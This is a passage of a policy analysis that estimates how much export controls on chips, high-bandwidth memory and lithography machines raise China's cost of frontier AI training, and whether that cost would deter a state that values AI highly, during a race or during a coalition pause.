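A state can also wait for better training methods. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, so a state that can afford only half of what a run needs today may be able to afford the whole run later. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the wait in months is

delay = 12 × log(cost multiple) ÷ log(g)

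A state that will spend only as much as its rival has to delay its training run if its computing costs more. If computing costs it twice as much, its money buys half as much, so it has to wait until the run needs only half the computing.

Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports Epoch AI's finding that the requirement halves about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year, and a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It also lists a threefold estimate, but that is based on the falling price of running models, not the cost of training them.

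Other methods give much higher estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The compute required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10, though the paper calls this method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, fitted trends to the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute.

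| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Delay at a multiple of 2 | At 3.5 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 22 months | 28 months |
| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 14 months | 19 months |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 4 months | 5 months |

The middle of the range is the most credible. It gives a delay of 6 to 8 months at a multiple of 2 and 14 to 19 months at a multiple of 5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, but warns against trusting the specific numbers.

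*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. This rate is relevant to a state with inferior chips, which is usually trying to catch up. But a commenter on the LessWrong version objects that the 60-fold figure depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with much less. A state trying to match an efficiently trained model should expect the compute requirement to fall more slowly.

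Past progress was also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which all leading language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. A smooth trend may therefore be a poor guide to the next year or two. The paper also finds much smaller gains at small scales, so a state with little computing may benefit less than the table indicates.

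Improvements in chips could also shorten the delay. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, a multiple of 5 delays the state by about 12 to 15 months instead of 14 to 19. But the delay could grow if the leading companies keep their methods secret or a coalition stops frontier research altogether, because the holdout state would then have to make more of the discoveries itself.

A fixed supply causes a longer delay than a high price. Nvidia's output in 2026 is 26 times Huawei's. If China had a twenty-sixth of the computing for a given model, it would wait 28 to 38 months at the same two middle rates, and more spending could not shorten the wait until factories produced more chips. This comparison is pessimistic because many companies share Nvidia's output, while Beijing could concentrate Huawei's chips on one model. The pooling calculation suggests that a single run in 2026 might face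 hardly any delay.

### Measures that limit quantity

Memory is currently the most effective thing to control for a coalition that wants to limit how much computing power a rich state can get. The American controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) show how much the timing of such controls matters. Washington announced them on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. That is enough for almost 900,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, about twice as many as Epoch AI expects the company to make this year. If the controls had taken effect the day they were announced, China would have lacked much of the HBM it has relied on since.

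Enforcement matters as much as the rule itself, because a state can still buy more computing power if the coalition fails to prevent smuggling. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers. At $15 a gigabyte, this would cost over $40 billion, about 15% of China's official defence budget. It would raise Huawei's output from just under 1 million to about 11 million H100-equivalents, which is still only about 11% of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible.

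Patel and colleagues argue that controls should also cover the tools for making HBM, and should apply to all of China instead of to listed companies. One Chinese firm can make the memory wafers while others drill the vertical connections and stack the dies, so if the ban covered only sales to CXMT, the other firms could still buy the tools.

Stopping the sale of DUV machines would do less in the short term. Fedasiuk and Torres want Washington and its allies to control machines based on what they can print, regardless of the buyer's declared use, and to deny applications to ship them to China by default. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's sales of immersion machines in 2024, so a ban would stop many sales. But China already has several hundred DUV machines, and Huawei's AI chips need only a small part of their capacity. A ban would matter more later in the decade, when memory is less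 scarce. It could also slow the growth of memory supply, because memory makers print their wafers on the same kind of machine.

Ending service on installed machines is the only one of these measures that could reduce China's existing capacity. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. Without it, machines would gradually lose accuracy or stop. Beijing could respond by reserving the remaining machines for AI chips. If AI chips take up two months of SMIC's advanced capacity a year, their production would not have to fall until SMIC had lost more than four-fifths of that capacity.

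The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban both sales and servicing. It sets a timetable for persuading allies and requires the United States to act alone if they refuse. The United States has some means of doing so because ASML's machines contain American parts, such as light sources from the Californian company Cymer. Fedasiuk and Torres expect serious friction with the Netherlands and probable retaliation from China, which provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024.

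### How fast money could expand supply

China can expand its capacity to make logic chips quickly by spending more money, and it already has. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier. Patel and colleagues cite reports that factories linked to Huawei could soon produce more than SMIC.

Memory will take longer, although CXMT does not lack cash. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times the figure a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use less than 9% of its wafers for HBM in 2026. If revenue is proportional to wafers, moving another 9% from ordinary memory to HBM would cost CXMT about $6 billion a year in ordinary-memory revenue. Beijing could subsidize the loss or order CXMT to make the switch.

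The delay comes afterwards, when CXMT has to install stacking equipment and then raise its yield by finding and fixing defects. A yield of 70%, like SK Hynix's, would almost triple CXMT's HBM output per wafer, but reaching it takes production experience as well as money. Epoch AI also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's monthly HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

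Huawei's 950PR gets around the problem by using ordinary memory that CXMT can already make in large quantities. A state in a hurry could order more such chips and accept that each would be slower at some tasks. Huawei's plans up to 2029 include no other chips of this kind, but Epoch AI notes that such plans can change if the shortage gets bad enough.

A much larger effort could substantially raise China's chip output by the end of the decade. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 14 to 20 times its output this year, but still less than Nvidia will make in 2026.

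## Does a cost penalty deter a state that sees AI as decisive?

A state that values frontier AI at $1 trillion, and gives itself a 10% chance of getting it, has reason to go ahead even if a year's research costs five times the normal price. But it would get far less computing power than a rival that spends the same amount, so it could still lose the race. It is unclear whether Beijing values frontier AI that highly. Its policy documents from 2025 and 2026 show more urgency about chips and using AI across the economy than about reaching the frontier.

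### The decision rule

The argument that price does not deter compares what a state expects to gain with what it expects to pay. The state proceeds if

chance of success × value of success > cost multiple × base cost + other costs

The base cost is what the programme would cost on the best chips. Other costs include losses from sanctions, sabotage and military attack, each weighted by how likely the state thinks it is. The value of success is how much better off the state would be with the technology than without it, so it includes any harm the state avoids by not falling behind.

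Take a programme that would cost $10 billion on the best chips, the earlier estimate for a leading developer's research for a year. It costs $20 billion at a multiple of 2 and $50 billion at a multiple of 5. The highest multiple a state would accept is its expected gain minus the other costs, divided by the base cost:

| State's view of AI | Value of success | Chance of success | Other costs | Highest acceptable multiple | At 2 | At 5 |
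|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | $1 trillion | 10% | none | 10 | trains | trains |
| Decisive, but success is unlikely | $1 trillion | 3% | none | 3 | trains | does not |
| Valuable | $300 billion | 10% | none | 3 | trains | does not |
| Decisive, with moderate sanctions | $1 trillion | 10% | $60 billion | 4 | trains | does not |
| Decisive, with heavy sanctions | $1 trillion | 10% | $100 billion | 0 | does not | does not |
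| Useful | $100 billion | 10% | none | 1 | does not | does not |

Raising the cost multiple from 2 to 5 changes a state's decision only if the expected gain, after other costs, is between $20 billion and $50 billion. With a 10% chance of success and no other costs, the state would have to value success at $200 billion to $500 billion, or 1% to 2.5% of China's yearly GDP. The increase would not deter a state that values success above that range, and a state that values it below that range would not train even at a multiple of 2.

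Some strategists would put the value far above that range. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". A few tens of billions of dollars would hardly matter to a government that believed this.

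In practice, governments do not spend without limit on a goal just because they value it highly, as Sweden's abandoned nuclear weapons programme shows. Leaders doubt the forecasts they receive and have other urgent uses for the money. The argument that a large enough value of success would justify any cost overlooks both constraints.

The rule also assumes a fixed chance of success, but the penalty can reduce it. If a multiple of 5 slows the state enough to cut its chance of success from 10% to 4%, the expected gain on a $1 trillion prize drops to $40 billion, less than the $50 billion bill. The state in the first row of the table would then reject a multiple of 5, although it seemed willing to accept 10.

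A state can also wait, and a high multiple makes waiting more attractive. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8 each year, a $50 billion programme will cost about $18 billion next year, saving $32 billion. At a multiple of 2, waiting saves only $13 billion. A state that is content to follow others should often wait. But in a race for a $1 trillion prize, a year's delay cancels the $32 billion saving if it reduces the chance of winning by just over 3 percentage points.

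### Whether to train and how much to train

A yes-or-no rule suits a project like the atomic bomb, where half a bomb is useless. AI training can be scaled down, so a state that decides against a full frontier programme can still run a smaller one. At a cost multiple of 5, the state in the table that sees AI as merely valuable would refuse to pay $50 billion for the full programme, but it could still spend $20 billion and get 40% of the computing.

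If inferior chips make compute five times as expensive, a fixed budget buys a fifth as much. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so the state's biggest run would be about the size of the frontier run a year earlier. If compute is twice as expensive, the lag is about five months. The state can use current methods, so its model would be better than last year's best. But if its rival's budget grows as fast as its own, the state never catches up in compute.

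A shortage of compute would limit more than training. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) lists other benefits of a lead in compute. The country ahead can try more research ideas and support more frontier companies. It can also run its finished models more often and let them reason for longer, which improves their answers.

A shortage of computing power didn't stop the Chinese developer MiniMax from building its M4 model, released in December 2026, but by its founder's account the shortage made the model worse. The founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 out of 100. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that he named limited computing power as the biggest constraint. MiniMax had redesigned the system so that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculations, and Yan said its overall efficiency had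 risen 55-fold in two months.

A government can offset some of the penalty by giving one laboratory most of the chips. CSIS forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but it argued that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. CSIS thought China could already match the largest American clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It expected this approach to fail once a single frontier model takes millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. The state also gives up competition between its own developers and has to pick the right laboratory.

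### A model of compute prices in an AI race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of how much compute rivals buy at different prices. Each player divides its compute between making its AI more capable ("performance") and making it less dangerous ("safety"):

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

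chance of winning = own performance ÷ total performance of all players

A and B measure how productive a player is. The exponents α and β set how quickly extra compute produces results, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as the AI becomes more capable. The safety score is the odds that a player avoids causing a disaster, so a score of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The winner gets a fixed prize if no disaster happens. If one does, nobody gets the prize and every player suffers a loss. Players pay for their compute either way.

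Jensen and colleagues then used a computer to search for equilibria, where no player could do better by changing only its own spending. They tested each result at many parameter values but did not prove it.

If the players are identical, a higher price of compute for all of them makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β, because doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the safety score by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, doubling lowers the score by 16%, since the added capability creates danger faster than the added safety work removes it. A higher price therefore reduces the risk. If θ is 0.5 instead, doubling raises the score by 19%, so a higher price increases the risk.

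A cost multiple raises the price for one player only. Jensen and colleagues studied the reverse, a subsidy that lowers the price for one player. If the subsidy is large enough, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%, because rivals can barely compete and the leader can put its compute into safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger. In most of their comparisons the subsidised player pays half as much as its competitor, so the competitor faces a cost multiple of 2. When safety is easy to combine with performance and every player can cause a disaster, helping a more productive leader is worse than helping the player behind, because the player behind neglects safety more as the gap widens. By the same logic, a coalition that imposes a moderate penalty on a trailing state might make that state's AI more dangerous.

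Jensen and colleagues note that players in their model cannot enter or leave the race. The model therefore addresses how much a state trains, not whether it trains. They also assume that a player gains from advanced AI only by winning. If a state wants the technology even without a rival, a huge subsidy no longer guarantees safety.

The effect of price on the race is easiest to see without safety and disasters. Two players who value the prize equally then spend the same amount of money, however different their prices are:

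spending = β × prize × chance of winning × chance of losing

A state that faces a multiple of 5 therefore ends up with a fifth of its rival's compute even if nobody fixes its budget. Its chance of winning depends on how strongly performance responds to compute:

| β | Same price | Multiple of 2 | Multiple of 3.5 | Multiple of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 47% | 44% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 35% | 31% |
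| 1 | 50% | 33% | 22% | 17% |

With β at 0.5, the value Jensen and colleagues use in their main example, a multiple of 5 reduces the state's expected profit from 37.5% of the prize to about 20%. The profit stays above zero at any multiple because the state can always buy less compute, so price alone never drives it out of this simplified race. At a multiple of 5, it would stay out only if taking part had a separate cost, such as sanctions, of more than about 20% of the prize.

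Real budgets are unequal, and the result depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for a contest between states. A winner-take-all prize is also a strong assumption. If coming second is worth nearly as much as coming first, the missing compute matters less.

### What the think tanks disagree about

IFP, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Epoch AI and the British institute Chatham House are mostly answering different questions, though they seem to disagree about whether cost matters.

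IFP asked whether China could afford a small premium. In October 2025 Washington was considering exports of the B30A, an Nvidia chip with about half the performance of the B300 at about half the price. IFP estimated that a cluster of B30As with the same total performance would need 1.1 times the spending on servers, twice the spending on networks and 0.8 times the spending on energy. Those items make up 71%, 19% and 10% of the cost of a B300 cluster, so the multiple is

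0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

IFP rounds this to a premium of about 20% and concludes that state subsidies could easily cover it. That conclusion is sound, since the unrounded premium on $10 billion of computing would be $2.4 billion. But the estimate is for an American chip made by TSMC, so it does not show that China could as easily subsidise a cost multiple of 3.5 or 5.

IFP's case against selling the B30A depends on quantity. IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, American companies would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms in 2026. With B30A sales, they would acquire less than 4 times as much. In the simplified race with β at 0.5, a state with a 31-fold disadvantage has a 15% chance of winning, and one with a fourfold disadvantage has a 33% chance.

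Writing for AEI, Fedasiuk and Torres point to what SMIC and Huawei already pay to make chips without EUV. Evidence from behaviour is more convincing than a forecast, but the quantities made this way were small. By their own account, Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, and most used wafers that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect. Huawei therefore had not yet paid the cost of making most of its chips domestically.

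Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, examined what China loses by paying more. They calculated that the 400,000 Ascend chips Huawei aimed to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. In practice, dozens of developers shared China's chips, and much of the computing went to running finished models. This helps explain why they expected China to be at a substantial disadvantage but to continue frontier training. AEI's finding that firms will pay is consistent with this expectation.

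Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that chips will remain a chokepoint. Smugglers get round the controls, developers find methods that need less compute, and countries increasingly benefit from spreading AI through society as well as from building the best model. The paper proposes that allies jointly enforce limits on training compute and controls on who can use advanced models and rent cloud computing.

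A rival with five times the compute can use better methods too, which weakens the point about them. Chatham House cites DeepSeek's cheap and competitive models, but DeepSeek trained its well-known models on Nvidia chips. The point about spreading AI is stronger. A hospital or factory may not need the best model, so a state can gain a great deal without matching the frontier. It still needs chips to run its models for millions of users, but Huawei's disadvantage is smaller in running models than in training them.

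China's official position is close to Epoch AI's on whether training continues, but more optimistic about the result. According to Xinhua's *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026), restrictions "may raise costs, but are unlikely to derail" Chinese AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, has an incentive to sound confident, but it also concedes that China is well behind in advanced chips.

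### Does Beijing see AI as decisive?

In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China promises to keep "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a forum post, objects that the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks AGI is the right reading because the same passage mentions general-purpose large models separately.

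Even on that reading, the commitment is mild. Trivium China suggests that the word "exploring" reflects doubt that ever-larger training runs are the only route to general AI. The government promises only feasibility studies for the largest computing clusters. It uses much stronger language about dependence on foreign technology, calling for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and several other fields. It also keeps economic development as its "central task" and devotes a chapter to bringing AI into industry, science, culture and public services.

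The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) argues the opposite, that the Chinese government wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide use, and sees each as helping the other. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI was a key strategic lever in global technological competition. The city of Beijing began backing an institute for general AI in 2020. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". That August, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued its "AI+" policy, which sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

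This shows that Xi thinks AI matters for national power, but it is weaker evidence of his views on AGI. The Jamestown Foundation concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and the 2025 policy is mostly about science, industry, consumption and government services. Urging officials to win an advantage also doesn't specify how much the country should pay for it.

Other observers mostly think China cares more about putting AI to use than about advancing the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese firms compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, partly because they lack chips and partly because of government policy. GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the Five-Year Plan favours broad deployment over an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who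 want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

Beijing cares about the use of AI, but Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, says it also sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Sylvia Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, took Xi's attendance at the World AI Conference in July 2026 as a sign that AI was becoming a pillar of geopolitical strategy.

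Opinion has also shifted as Chinese models have improved. In 2025, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argued that Beijing put long-term development first. A year later, another article in The Wire China called it a misconception that China does not take AGI seriously, citing Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. But private companies built both models, so they are better evidence of those companies' ambitions than of what the government would pay.

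Qian explains the evidence as a whole most convincingly. She describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not convinced, and says scientists are gradually bringing the idea to the leadership. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo session that Xi chaired in April 2025. Many of these scientists expect general intelligence to require robots that learn by acting in the physical world. She suggests that a shortage of compute encourages this view, because China's factories give it an advantage in that approach. If so, the cost penalty may already have reduced the gain Beijing expects from matching American training runs.

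She also warns against judging ambition by official language. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. American companies would call that a step towards self-improving AI, but the institute presented it as support for the state's plans to spread AI.

Beijing probably places a high value on having good AI, but it is less clear how much it values having the best. Xinhua reports an official goal of more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.5 trillion) for AI-related industries by the end of 2030. Models a year behind the frontier could do much of the work this requires. A high cost multiple would then lead Beijing to train smaller models, as firms already do. Its refusal of Nvidia's H200s suggests that it will accept some delay for the sake of its chip industry.

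That could change quickly if the leadership came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. Qian quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who worries that a country that reaches this conclusion late has to pay more to catch up and may take dangerous steps.

### A holdout during a coalition pause

In a race, a state with a fifth of its rival's compute stays about a year behind in the size of its training runs. But if a coalition stops training frontier models and China carries on, the frontier that China has to match no longer advances. On the more cautious of the earlier estimates of how fast methods improve, a state facing five times the cost could afford to match that frontier after 14 to 28 months, and would then take the lead.

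The pause therefore raises the chance of success. If that chance rises from 10% to 30%, the expected gain on a $1 trillion prize rises from $100 billion to $300 billion. The highest cost multiple the state would accept for a year of frontier research then rises from 10 to 30, so a multiple of 5 is unlikely to deter it.

Whether the value of success also rises depends on why the state wanted AI. A government that hopes to dominate others gains more if it is the only one still training, but one that mainly fears falling behind has less reason to continue once its rival has stopped. Suppose $700 billion of the $1 trillion came from avoiding the harm of losing to the United States, and a pause removes that danger. A 30% chance of the remaining $300 billion is worth $90 billion, slightly less than the state expected to gain in the race. The pause reduces the state's incentive in this way only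 if the state can verify that the coalition has stopped.

The holdout's view of the danger matters even more. A coalition would presumably pause because it thought frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the holdout believes success would bring a 10% chance of a disaster costing it $10 trillion, about half of China's yearly GDP. With a 30% chance of success, the expected loss is $300 billion and the expected gain is $270 billion, so the holdout should stop even if the chips are free. If it thinks the risk is 1%, the expected gain is nine times the expected loss, and it has a strong reason to continue.

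Sanctions can also deter a state more than the price of chips does. Raising the cost multiple from 2 to 5 adds $30 billion to a year of frontier research, or about 0.15% of China's GDP. Trade sanctions that cost China 1% of GDP would add about $200 billion a year. But sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and the state will discount a threat that it expects the coalition to abandon. If it sees only a 10% chance of such sanctions, they add $20 billion to its expected costs. A threat to attack data centres is even less credible, because China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons.

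The coalition also has to find the project. CSIS suggests that China could hide a large cluster at an aluminium smelter or near a hydroelectric dam, where heavy electricity use looks normal, and that Washington might learn of a major advance only one or two years later. Inferior chips make hiding harder because they need more power, and the penalty may do more to expose such a project than to make it unaffordable. The smallest Nvidia cluster for one of the largest training runs of 2026 needs about 165 megawatts, while an equivalent Huawei cluster would draw roughly 500 to 1,500 megawatts.

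A coalition could also raise the multiple. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites practitioners who say that Chinese frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips abroad. A coalition that included the countries hosting those chips could close the gaps left by the American rental rule. But if the coalition's companies stopped buying chips for training, chipmakers and owners of spare hardware would have more reason to sell secretly to the holdout.

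If China joined the coalition, holdouts could not legally buy chips from Nvidia or Huawei, and they would be easier to sanction. Deterrence would then depend on Chinese enforcement, since a few tens of thousands of diverted Huawei chips would be enough for a training run the size of Kimi K3's.

No such coalition is in prospect. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments planned another exchange on risks and benefits by November 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, said that the talks must not drift towards global governance. A state deciding today whether to build frontier AI on inferior chips therefore has no agreed international penalties to add to its costs.
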